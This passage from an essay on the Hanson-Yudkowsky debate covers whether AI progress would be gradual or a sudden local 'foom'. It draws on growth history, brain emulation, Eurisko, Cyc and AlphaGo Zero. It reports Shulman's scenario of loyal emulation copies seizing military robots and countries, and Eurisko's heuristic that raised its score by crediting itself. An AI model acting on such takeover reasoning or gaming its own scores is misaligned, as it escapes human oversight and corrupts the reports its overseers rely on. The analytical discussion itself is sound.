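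Hanson tested the method on past data. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicts that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicts only 22-fold growth, mainly because it puts the transition to industry 40 years too late. This is a respectable result for a century of growth within a mode that had already begun, but it doesn't test whether the method can predict a mode that hasn't begun, which is what Hanson wanted it for. He was fairly modest about this himself, writing in the abstract of the paper's final version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

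### Why would the leaders gain less each time?

The growth record consists of world totals, so even a perfect record would not count against the basement scenario. A total can double every fortnight whether millions of firms share the growth or one project has all of it. To show that the growth would be shared, Hanson needed a separate argument about what he called transition inequality, meaning how much the first to adopt a new growth mode gain over everyone else.

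He thought that these gains had shrunk with every transition. The first humans displaced their nearest rivals almost completely. Farmers took over much of the hunters' land, but hunters could also learn to farm. Britain began the Industrial Revolution and did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on other regions. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post of June 2008, Hanson suggested three reasons for the trend:

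1. Fewer generations now pass during one doubling of the economy. If a leader's advantage lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, its descendants have less time to multiply before others catch up.
2. People have become better at sharing information. When a new skill can spread only through the offspring of those who have it, they must replace everyone else. When others can copy it, they need not.
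3. Economies depend on each other over larger and larger areas, and it is harder to displace a trading partner than an isolated rival.

He concluded that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

The first reason looks weak for machines. At 25 years per generation, the hunting economy took about 9,000 human generations to double and the farming economy about 36, while the modern economy doubles in less than one. Software can copy itself in minutes, so even a two-week doubling would span thousands of machine generations, reversing the trend toward fewer generations per doubling. Hanson acknowledged that this reason was sensitive to generation times and trusted the other two more.

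Those two are stronger, but they depend on developers leaking what they know and needing what others make. A commenter on the post pointed out that anyone can look at a farm or a factory and copy it, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. If an AI project could also do without outside suppliers, it would be more like the first humans than like Victorian Britain.

Hanson thought that the leading project in a race to build thinking machines would be at most about a year ahead. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, a year contains 26 doublings, enough for the leader to grow 67-million-fold. His argument therefore also depends on leads shrinking roughly in proportion to doubling times. He assumed that they would, based on three past transitions.

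### Why emulations?

Hanson's growth figures don't show which invention would start the next mode, so in the IEEE Spectrum article he looked for one that could have so large an effect. He ruled out anything that improves only one sector, because energy, transport, farming and construction each account for a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human workers in most jobs would affect the whole economy.

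Hanson gave three reasons why such machines would make growth much faster. A factory can build a machine worker far more quickly than parents and schools can raise a human one. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a machine worker would fall at that rate too. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers. All three reasons apply even if the machines are only about as capable as people, provided there are very many of them.

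He thought copying a brain would be the quickest way to get them. Whole-brain emulation requires a detailed scan of one person's brain, a model of how each type of brain cell turns its inputs into outputs, and a computer fast enough to run the emulation. Nobody would need to understand how the brain produces thought. Hanson believed the scanners and computers would be ready within a few decades, but that the cell models might take longer.

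In "Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November 2008, he described how this might happen in a market. Nobody tries to build an emulation as long as an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars. Once the cost falls below a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative but costs far more to run than a human worker's wages. News of the success draws enormous investment to its rivals. The leader works to make its emulation cheaper, first through large, easy savings and then through thousands of small ones. As soon as an emulation costs less than a skilled worker, some project starts selling copies, because the revenue is irresistible. Different projects may be the first to build an emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to make them really cheap. The winners become extremely rich, and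 a leading country might dominate the world about as much as Britain once did.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman accepted the technology and disputed the economics. If an emulation can do skilled work for less than a human wage, he argued, the first job its makers should give it is to improve emulations. He expressed the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on the design. The hardware, h, is the computing power the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge accumulates. In a short period the project adds

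ds/dt = h · e(s)

researcher-years of knowledge. Suppose e rises in proportion to s. Knowledge then doubles at a steady rate, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge ten times as fast. If e rises faster than s, the doublings themselves get shorter. If it rises more slowly, they get longer. Nobody knew which case would apply, but in all three a project that suddenly acquired a great deal of hardware would speed up at once. Shulman thought that a government could supply it by taking over the project and handing it a large share of the country's server farms.

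The workforce could also be unusually united. A project might scan a few people who share its aims and run a million copies of them. Shulman thought the copies would stay loyal if their managers regularly restored them from saved versions and tested every change. Such a group could take control of military robots and then of other countries. He saw two ways to deal with this danger, which were treaties backed by inspection and trust in the leader's motives.

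Hanson doubted that the copies would cooperate so well, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He also accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. He argued that a project that uses its own emulations for research gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so they really cost the project the market price, the same as they cost its rivals. James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that the leader's research would be much cheaper than anyone else's only while it alone knew how to make cheap emulations, and that selling them would put that secret at risk.

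Hanson's point about cost holds if there is a market in emulations, but the leader decides whether there is one. If it rents its emulations out, it earns income but loses part of its lead, because competitors can use them to catch up. A firm that wants income this year might still rent them out, but one that expects to control an entire industry in two years probably wouldn't. A government that saw a military advantage in them would be even less likely to. Shulman therefore showed that emulations, Hanson's favourite technology, don't guarantee the kind of transition Hanson expected. Shulman's takeover scenario also depended on loyal copies, plenty of hardware and secrecy, so he did not show that it was likely.

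Yudkowsky had a different objection. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations perhaps a thousand times more efficient without driving them mad. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could do that would understand the software well enough to make the emulations smarter. He thought the era of ordinary human minds running on computers would therefore be short and end in the kind of self-improvement he had been describing.

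### Do farming and self-improving AI belong in one class?

Yudkowsky's main objection was to relying on the growth record. He had told Hanson in June that growth over time was the wrong graph. He wanted one that compared the intelligent effort put into a search for better designs with the quality of the resulting designs. As an example, he imagined that the next great invention was a series of drugs, each of which raised people's IQ by five points. He could believe that the economy would then double every seven years or so, but not that the drugs and a self-improving superintelligence would both lead to a doubling time of one month.

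Hanson answered that his forecast averaged over all the inventions that might come next, and that he was unsure what rate would follow from any particular one. This is a fair defence, but it means that someone who already knows the next invention will be a self-improving AI has no reason to use the average.

The two then argued about when the past can guide predictions. If a project resembled many earlier ones, Yudkowsky was happy to go by how those had turned out. For something without precedent, he thought the best anyone could do was trace the causes and draw loose conclusions. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that steady trend, so he expected progress to speed up if minds that ran a million times faster took over their work, though he could not say by how much. He thought that giving brains, farming, industry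 and self-improving AI the same name very nearly assumed the conclusion. The only event he would compare with self-improving AI was the appearance of the first molecule that could copy itself.

Hanson replied that whether two things are alike depends on what one wants to know about them. A hammer and a mask, for example, may be similar when used as wall decorations but different when carried. For questions about growth, he still preferred economists' tested concepts to Yudkowsky's new ones.

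Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's claim that the greatest changes are those that alter the process doing the improving. He inferred from it that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps look about the same size. He also doubted that writing, which Yudkowsky counted among the important changes, had caused farming, because few early farmers could write and what people wrote didn't help with the crops. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his theory and that population was a poor measure of progress. For example, if wolves evolve to hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy, the same territory may support fewer of them.

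Yudkowsky was right about the wolves, but if growth in numbers cannot test his theory, something else has to, and he offered only rough qualitative checks. Hanson told him that without a link to the historical record he could hardly be very confident. But Hanson's own tested concepts came mostly from the industrial era, and he was using them to predict its end. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

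In a comment on the e-book (Econlib, 2013), the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, but he saw little reason to expect it at all. He argued from experience that clever people who study intelligence don't become cleverer, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off. Several readers replied that people cannot edit their brains as a program can edit its code, and that a process may level off far above the human range.

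### Later work on the same record

David Roodman, an economist then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, went back to the long record and did without separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lets the growth rate rise smoothly with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s · yᴮ

Here y is world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%. Each doubling therefore takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and his median date for reaching infinity was 2047.

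He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might either grow enormously or collapse. He did not believe output would become infinite. Earlier predictions of such dates have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, so the curve stopped fitting long before that date.

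Roodman also noticed an odd implication of Hanson's model. If history is a combination of exponential curves that have all been running from the beginning, then the industrial economy was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice. Roodman's own smooth curve avoids this, but it also makes farming and industry look like small fluctuations in one long acceleration, which would leave Hanson without distinct jumps to extrapolate. It still supports Hanson's broader point that the world economy as a whole can accelerate dramatically.

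Anyone who fits a smooth curve to economic history has to explain why growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating. Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman, addressed this in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. For most of history, more output meant more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. That loop broke around the end of the nineteenth century, because richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, examines how AI might restore it. If machines can do the work of people, an economy can turn its output directly into more workers, and Hanson's emulations are the purest example of this.

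All of these curves depend on the same uncertain numbers. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that population estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to establish a long, smooth acceleration. The record might contain only one clear change, the Industrial Revolution. The data sets also support each other less than they seem to. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's series, the best-known alternative to De Long's, relies heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the period before 1500. De Long's population figures trace back to the same atlas. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, agreed that the data were so bad that elaborate math might add little to a verbal argument.

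Poor data weaken the case for distinct growth modes more than they weaken Hanson's estimates of doubling times. If the human population two million years ago was 100,000 instead of 10,000, hunters doubled their numbers about every 375,000 years instead of every 230,000, and the jump to farming becomes somewhat larger. But there are so few data points between the beginning and end of the hunting era that nobody can tell whether hunters multiplied steadily or in bursts separated by disasters. Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, concluded in *A note on historical economic growth* that only the modern speed-up is indisputable, and that either a new mode or continuous acceleration could explain it.

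### Does a new growth mode show in the figures for 2026?

In 2026 the large economies were still growing by single-digit percentages a year, well below Davidson's threshold of 30% for explosive growth. At 4% a year, an economy takes nearly 18 years to double. In the United States, output per hour was rising more slowly than output itself.

The world economy has not reached the full growth rate of Hanson's industrial mode. In his preferred model, the new part of the economy equals the old part in 2020, so the growth rate that year should be halfway between their separate rates, which gives a doubling time of about 12 or 13 years. Roodman found that world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Growth had therefore fallen below the model's curve before anyone could test whether AI would raise it above the curve.

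However, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence against a switch that has just begun. In an imaginary transition in Hanson's growth paper, growth is only 6% faster than before in the first year with a noticeable effect. A growth rate of 3% would become about 3.2%, which looks like any slightly better year. Hanson calculated that if the switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of a clear departure from the normal ups and downs.

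## Does intelligence rest on a few insights or on a great deal of knowledge?

Whether one program could outgrow the world depends on what makes a mind powerful, so growth statistics can't settle the question. At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because Yudkowsky was inclined to attribute a mind's power to its architecture, while Hanson was inclined to attribute it to the mind's content.

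A mind's architecture is its general design, including the way it learns, and its content is what it holds within that design. If one identical twin becomes a surgeon and the other a trawler captain, their minds have nearly the same architecture but very different content.

Hanson explained in a December 2008 comment that by "content" he meant anything within an architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well, not just facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". The surgeon's habit of checking one reading first is content in this sense, and so are a newborn's expectations about which patterns matter.

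This blurs the line between architecture and content. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that if an architecture consists of a million little pieces, he would call most of it content. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether most of a mind's power comes from a few general ideas or from a vast number of particular ones.

A few days later, in "Debating Yudkowsky", Hanson argued that the basement scenario requires powerful insights into thinking in general that nobody had yet found, and that an AI built around one of them would have to find the next faster than all the other teams combined. He did not count the speed of silicon chips or the ease of editing code as reasons one team would pull ahead, since every competing team would have those advantages.

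The two men were closer than this suggests. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was a case of raw data entering the right architecture. Hanson answered that a baby also inherits a lot of information about what to attend to, and has parents who point things out and tell it things. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, except that its programmers would build in far less at the start. Hanson doubted that such an AI would get far unless it could absorb large parts of what humanity already knew. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture alone.

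### Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Both men used Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote at Stanford University, as evidence. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, traces it to Lenat's doctoral project, the Automated Mathematician (AM). Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM progressed from sets to whole numbers, arithmetic and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to run out of good ideas and produced ones such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%.

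Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics suited sets but not the numbers it had moved on to. He wanted Eurisko to find new heuristics for itself. Lenat and Brown admit in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was much harder than it had seemed. AM made new mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of LISP code, and an altered piece often described another sensible concept. When Lenat altered heuristics in the same way, he nearly always got something useless.

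Lenat, in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, describes the solution. He divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, its actions, its past record and so on, so that a change to one slot usually gave a meaningful variant. Eurisko then worked in a loop:

1. It chose a topic, such as games, and the most promising task on that topic's list.
2. It collected the heuristics that might help with the task and applied them.
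3. It recorded what they had produced and how long they took, and the scores of concepts and heuristics rose or fell accordingly.

Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so it could apply them to one another and revise them. Lenat also stored the loop that ran the heuristics in this form, hoping that the program would improve it, but every attempt caused bugs and Eurisko never succeeded. A seed AI would most need to be able to improve this kind of procedure.

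### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game set in space. Players had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and chose about fifty features of each ship. Lenat, who had never played, typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks and had Eurisko design fleets and simulate battles between them. After each battle, Eurisko compared the two fleets, used the differences to form possible design rules, and tested those rules in further battles. One rule that survived was to choose a value close to, but not at, the extreme allowed.

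After 1,300 hours of computing and about 10,000 simulated battles, Lenat took the resulting fleet to the 1981 national championship in California. Most of his opponents had about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. Lenat won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only about a week before the 1982 championship, but he won again with mostly fast ships that had no armour. They told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

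Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, and Lenat did not claim that it understood naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought that the program's lack of common sense had helped, since it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

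Lenat also did much of the work himself. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on LessWrong, suspects that even 40% is too much credit for Eurisko, because Lenat was promoting his software. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so at least one human player had found much of the same design without Eurisko.

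The results in mathematics were more modest. In about 500 hours Eurisko evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. One heuristic reached a very high score by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful concepts. Eurisko eventually stopped making progress, much as AM had, because its heuristics for producing new heuristics also stopped yielding anything useful unless Lenat added more by hand.

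### Two explanations for why it stopped

Lenat decided that Eurisko got stuck because it knew too little. He thought people avoid this problem because they know about so many things that they can always borrow an idea from another subject. A doctor, for instance, can think about an infection in terms of a military campaign. Hanson found this plausible and summed up the lesson as "architecture is overrated".

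Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge of the structure of a range of problems. He gave the example of calculus, which lets people directly solve many physics problems whose answers they would otherwise have to search for one by one. Eurisko's heuristics helped it choose where to search next, but gave it no comparable knowledge.

Either explanation fits the facts, since a program would slow down and stop whether it lacked knowledge or a better method. A fairer test would keep the architecture and add a great deal of knowledge. Lenat spent the rest of his career on something like this, although he also changed the architecture.

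### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat began a project called Cyc, whose staff would type in the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Lenat (1995) gives these examples: nobody eats while asleep; a person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is not; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough of these statements. Around 1990 he thought this would happen by the mid-1990s.

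Hanson defended the project in "I Heart Cyc", a post of 1 December 2008. He argued that AI researchers had been too comfortable starting every program from scratch and needed to pool what they built. He conceded that people had reasonable complaints about Cyc's logical notation, its secrecy and its focus on answering questions instead of acting. Cyc also seemed to him to have only a small fraction of common sense so far, and he thought it gave little hope of human-level AI soon. But no other collection of knowledge came close to it in size and scope. Hanson expected that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

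Yudkowsky replied that almost none of Cyc's content was knowledge. He proposed a test: replace every English name in a program with a random, meaningless token and see what the program can still do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, because its skill doesn't depend on the names of the pieces. In Cyc, "Paris is the capital of France" would become something like "G17 G4 G92". Yudkowsky thought that Cyc might still be able to count and check simple logic, but that its apparent knowledge of the real world would vanish.

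Hanson objected that the same test would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, since conversation depends on using the words other people use. He was right that the test is unfair to a program whose job is to answer questions in English, but Yudkowsky's criticism still holds. Someone who lost every word could still recognise Paris from a photograph or find the way to the station. Cyc had no senses and could not act, so its tokens were connected only to other tokens and to the English that its staff typed.

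Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers could already do many things chimpanzees can't, and that researchers should start with whatever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones. He didn't know whether answering encyclopedia questions was that ability, and he thought Yudkowsky didn't either.

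By 2011 Yudkowsky was counting Cyc as evidence against Hanson, because it had been given a great deal of knowledge and had not taken off. Hanson replied that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. That was true, but until somebody specified how much was enough, no failure of Cyc could count against Hanson's theory.

Cyc eventually found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work for banks in which the program spotted a possible case of insider dealing. It had inferred from an organisational chart that two people once sat next to each other and therefore knew each other. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Hanson had expected other projects to import Cyc's knowledge,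 but few made much use of it.

Lenat died in 2023. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, argued that researchers still had to reach Lenat's goal of machine common sense, even if by another route. Language models have since absorbed far more everyday knowledge from text than Cyc's staff typed in.

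Cyc is strong evidence that people can't build a general intelligence by writing down common sense one statement at a time. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's wider claim that minds depend mostly on content, because he defines content to include habits of attention, and a list of statements about peanut butter and tables contains hardly any of those. That also made Cyc a poor example for him to defend.

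### Yudkowsky's case for a compact core

Yudkowsky thought that people overrate knowledge because it is the only part of their thinking they can see. They know what they have learned, but not how their brains store a memory or recognise a face. All healthy people have much the same brain machinery, so they rarely see what happens when it differs, and he said you have to look at a chimpanzee to find out.

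Humans and chimpanzees separated about five million years ago and have almost exactly the same brain areas, though some of ours are larger. Yudkowsky thought this was too little time for evolution to build complex new machinery. Yet four chimpanzees, with about as much brain between them as one human, can't compete with a human. He mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo (he called him a chimpanzee) who impressively picked up human symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his mother, but who did not go on to do science.

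He also argued from the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he believed at least 90% of it was junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes, with about 30,000 genes, to specify the whole body as well as the brain. He thought the brain's design was simpler than the operating system Windows Vista.

Natural selection also adds information to a design slowly. If two parents have sixteen children and only two of them reproduce, selection has narrowed sixteen possibilities to two, which is three bits of information. At that rate, selection could have added less than 100 kilobytes in the roughly 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky mentioned another calculation that allows evolution to work faster.

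These figures mean that genes can't specify billions of separate details of the brain. But 75 megabytes is as much text as several dozen long books and could describe thousands of small tricks, so the brain's design may not rest on a handful of ideas. The figures also limit only what a baby inherits, and most of what Hanson meant by content is learned over the decades that follow.

Yudkowsky estimated the number of missing insights by comparing what *The MIT Encyclopedia of Cognitive Sciences* presents as understood with what it leaves open. He took Judea Pearl's work on causes and probabilities as an example of one insight and asked how many more of that size an AI would need. His intuitive answer was about ten. He said it was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. One weakness of this estimate is that an encyclopedia can only describe gaps that someone has already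 noticed.

Hanson instead attributed the gap between people and chimpanzees to culture. Once people had language, they could pass on what they learned instead of waiting for it to enter their genes. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, so a small biological difference could eventually have had an enormous effect. He added that chimpanzees could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders, as domesticated animals are. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson didn't answer the question and said only that laboratories have plenty of roles that don't require much intelligence.

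Hanson's point about culture is stronger, and it changes what the chimpanzee case can prove. A small change in inherited design made possible everything people have done since, which supports Yudkowsky. But the first people to have it gained no quick advantage in numbers, and their descendants needed many thousands of years to build up the knowledge that makes people powerful now. Hanson thought that if a group of humans with somewhat better brains started over alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. He granted that one such change in design had happened and asked how many more there were to find.

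Yudkowsky expected a machine to catch up by thinking faster. If it thought like a person but a million times faster, it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the time since Socrates would pass for it in less than a day. Hanson replied that everybody else would have fast computers too, so the machine in the basement would still need a better idea of its own.

### Hanson's case for countless details

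Hanson relied mainly on studies of innovation. Economists who trace how locomotives and other machines improved find mostly small steps, in which a few good ideas required a great deal of detailed work. Innovations that help with many different tasks are rarer, and they usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so Hanson thought a single idea that greatly improved all of it would be very unusual. Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence would eventually improve in small steps, but expected some very large insights at the beginning.

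Hanson also drew on his own time in AI research. Older researchers had told him that nearly all new architectures were old ones rearranged and renamed. He thought that most successes had come when computers got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, or when a team combined many small contributions, as IBM had with Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. His testimony is informed, but the field he described had not yet produced a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky could say this was because the important insights were still missing.

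Hanson's favourite comparison was between minds and cities such as New York. In "Is the City-ularity Near?", a post from 2010, he cited an estimate that the land in and around New York, without its buildings, was worth $28 trillion in 2006. The city's layout dates largely from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well. Hanson imagined clever people who discover a grand mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. He wrote that nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting a great many details right. He thought minds also have so many interdependent parts that gradual improvement works better than a complete redesign.

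At Jane Street, Hanson compared intelligence to a city, saying that few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a function, and that the question of where a car's "forwardness" comes from has an answer.

The desert city is a weaker example than it looks, because a program doesn't have to persuade millions of people to move before it can work. People stay in New York largely because other people are there, and would stay even if the new city were far better designed. Hanson's point about interdependent parts is stronger, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's car. Engineers had the basic idea of the car in the nineteenth century and have been improving the details ever since.

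The Jane Street audience also found the question difficult. Yudkowsky's side led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, but Hanson's won by 33 to 32 afterwards, with twenty fewer people taking a side.

### What would each argument need?

Yudkowsky said that Hanson had to show both that minds need a lot of content and that there is no "master trick" for producing it. Yudkowsky thought science looked like such a trick, since chemists and biologists built up quite different bodies of knowledge with the same experimental method. Hanson answered that people had probably tried something like science many times before, and that it succeeded only when enough people were doing it and sharing their results.

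So Hanson's argument depends on content being slow to acquire, even for an excellent learner. He had some grounds for this, as most employees are useful because they have learned a particular job from practice and from colleagues, and much of that knowledge is not written down. But he also accepted that content could arrive all at once, so a mind that depends mostly on content could still appear suddenly. A brain emulation that is almost right does nothing useful, whereas one that works has everything the original person knew. He compared this to decoding a message from aliens, which is noise until somebody finds the code and then reveals one secret after another.

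The evidence from the genome and chimpanzees bears only on whether compact insights exist. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that the missing insights be few enough for a small group to find, and that they improve learning in general, not just one skill. The AI must then gather what it needs faster than billions of people who already have most of it and have computers of their own. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself treated whether compact insights exist as a separate question from how soon, and by how large a group, they might be found.

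A simple, general learning method might exist but be of little use until it has processed an enormous amount of material. Yudkowsky would then be right that the main ideas are few, and Hanson would be right that a machine that knows very little can't take over the world.

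## Which view do AlphaGo Zero and language models support?

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Yudkowsky claimed on Facebook that progress in Go had confirmed what he predicted in the debate. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that a small team working in secret can sometimes improve a product a great deal with a single innovation, but he still thought gains that large were rare. During the match, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that a game against a superhuman program might look even to human experts until the program won. He then added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly undermined this suggestion.

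AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, so it was hard to tell how much of its strength came from human content. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It was the first clean test of Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over whether architecture or content matters more.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind gave the program the rules of Go and a neural network with random settings. The network looks at a position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a guess at the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Training repeats a loop:

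1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play, using p to choose which moves to try and v to judge where they lead. This search produces π, a better set of move probabilities than p.
2. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 or −1.
3. It adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller, along with a penalty that keeps the settings from growing too large:

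(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term shrinks as the network predicts the winner more accurately, and the second shrinks as the network's choice of moves before searching gets closer to the search's result. The next search then starts from a better network and finds even better moves.

DeepMind ran this loop for three days, and the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89–11.

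AlphaGo Zero played these matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but training it took far more computing power. At about 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, the 4.9 million training games amount to about 390 million seconds of play. DeepMind therefore needed the equivalent of 1,500 such machines to finish them in three days.

DeepMind also made two comparisons that come unusually close to separating architecture from content. In the first, it trained a copy of the network on human expert games. The copy predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. In the second, DeepMind kept the training games the same and changed the network's design. A newer type of network added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into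 one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97% of games.

So a Go program could do without human content, and its design mattered a great deal. But AlphaGo Zero built up its own content, in Hanson's sense of any learned habit of where to look as well as knowledge, over millions of games. Human knowledge of the game also had some value, since AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human players use, though it later came to prefer others.

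### Yudkowsky's claim and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to be an obstacle to any sudden rise in AI's abilities. People had spent centuries learning to play Go, and a program that used none of that knowledge played better. He recalled saying that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and thought AlphaGo Zero supported this.

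Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. They improved because their makers refined and simplified the design, not because the programs rewrote themselves. Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom had rested on self-improvement, but he concluded from Go that AI could improve at something like that pace before self-improvement began. He admitted that he hadn't predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

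Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He expected Hanson's side to respond that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast AI can't learn quickly. If so, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

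Hanson replied that the issue was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world over a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Computer scientists had long used simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or making predictions by linear regression. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty, and he expected the same to be true of general intelligence.

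This is a good answer about general intelligence, because most ordinary work lacks Go's perfect rules, fully visible board and undisputed winner. Hanson was less convincing about complexity. As one reader objected, AlphaGo Zero was more than an extra tool, because it had beaten and replaced a more complicated program. Two months later DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and shogi by nearly the same method, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

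Hanson said he would respect evidence about how complicated strong, broad systems turn out to be. A reader who leaned his way said that a long record of AI systems gaining ability without gaining complexity would count fairly strongly for Yudkowsky. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a set of notes from a 2019 interview, lists other things that could change his view, including big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance and signs of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

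### Why both sides can claim language models

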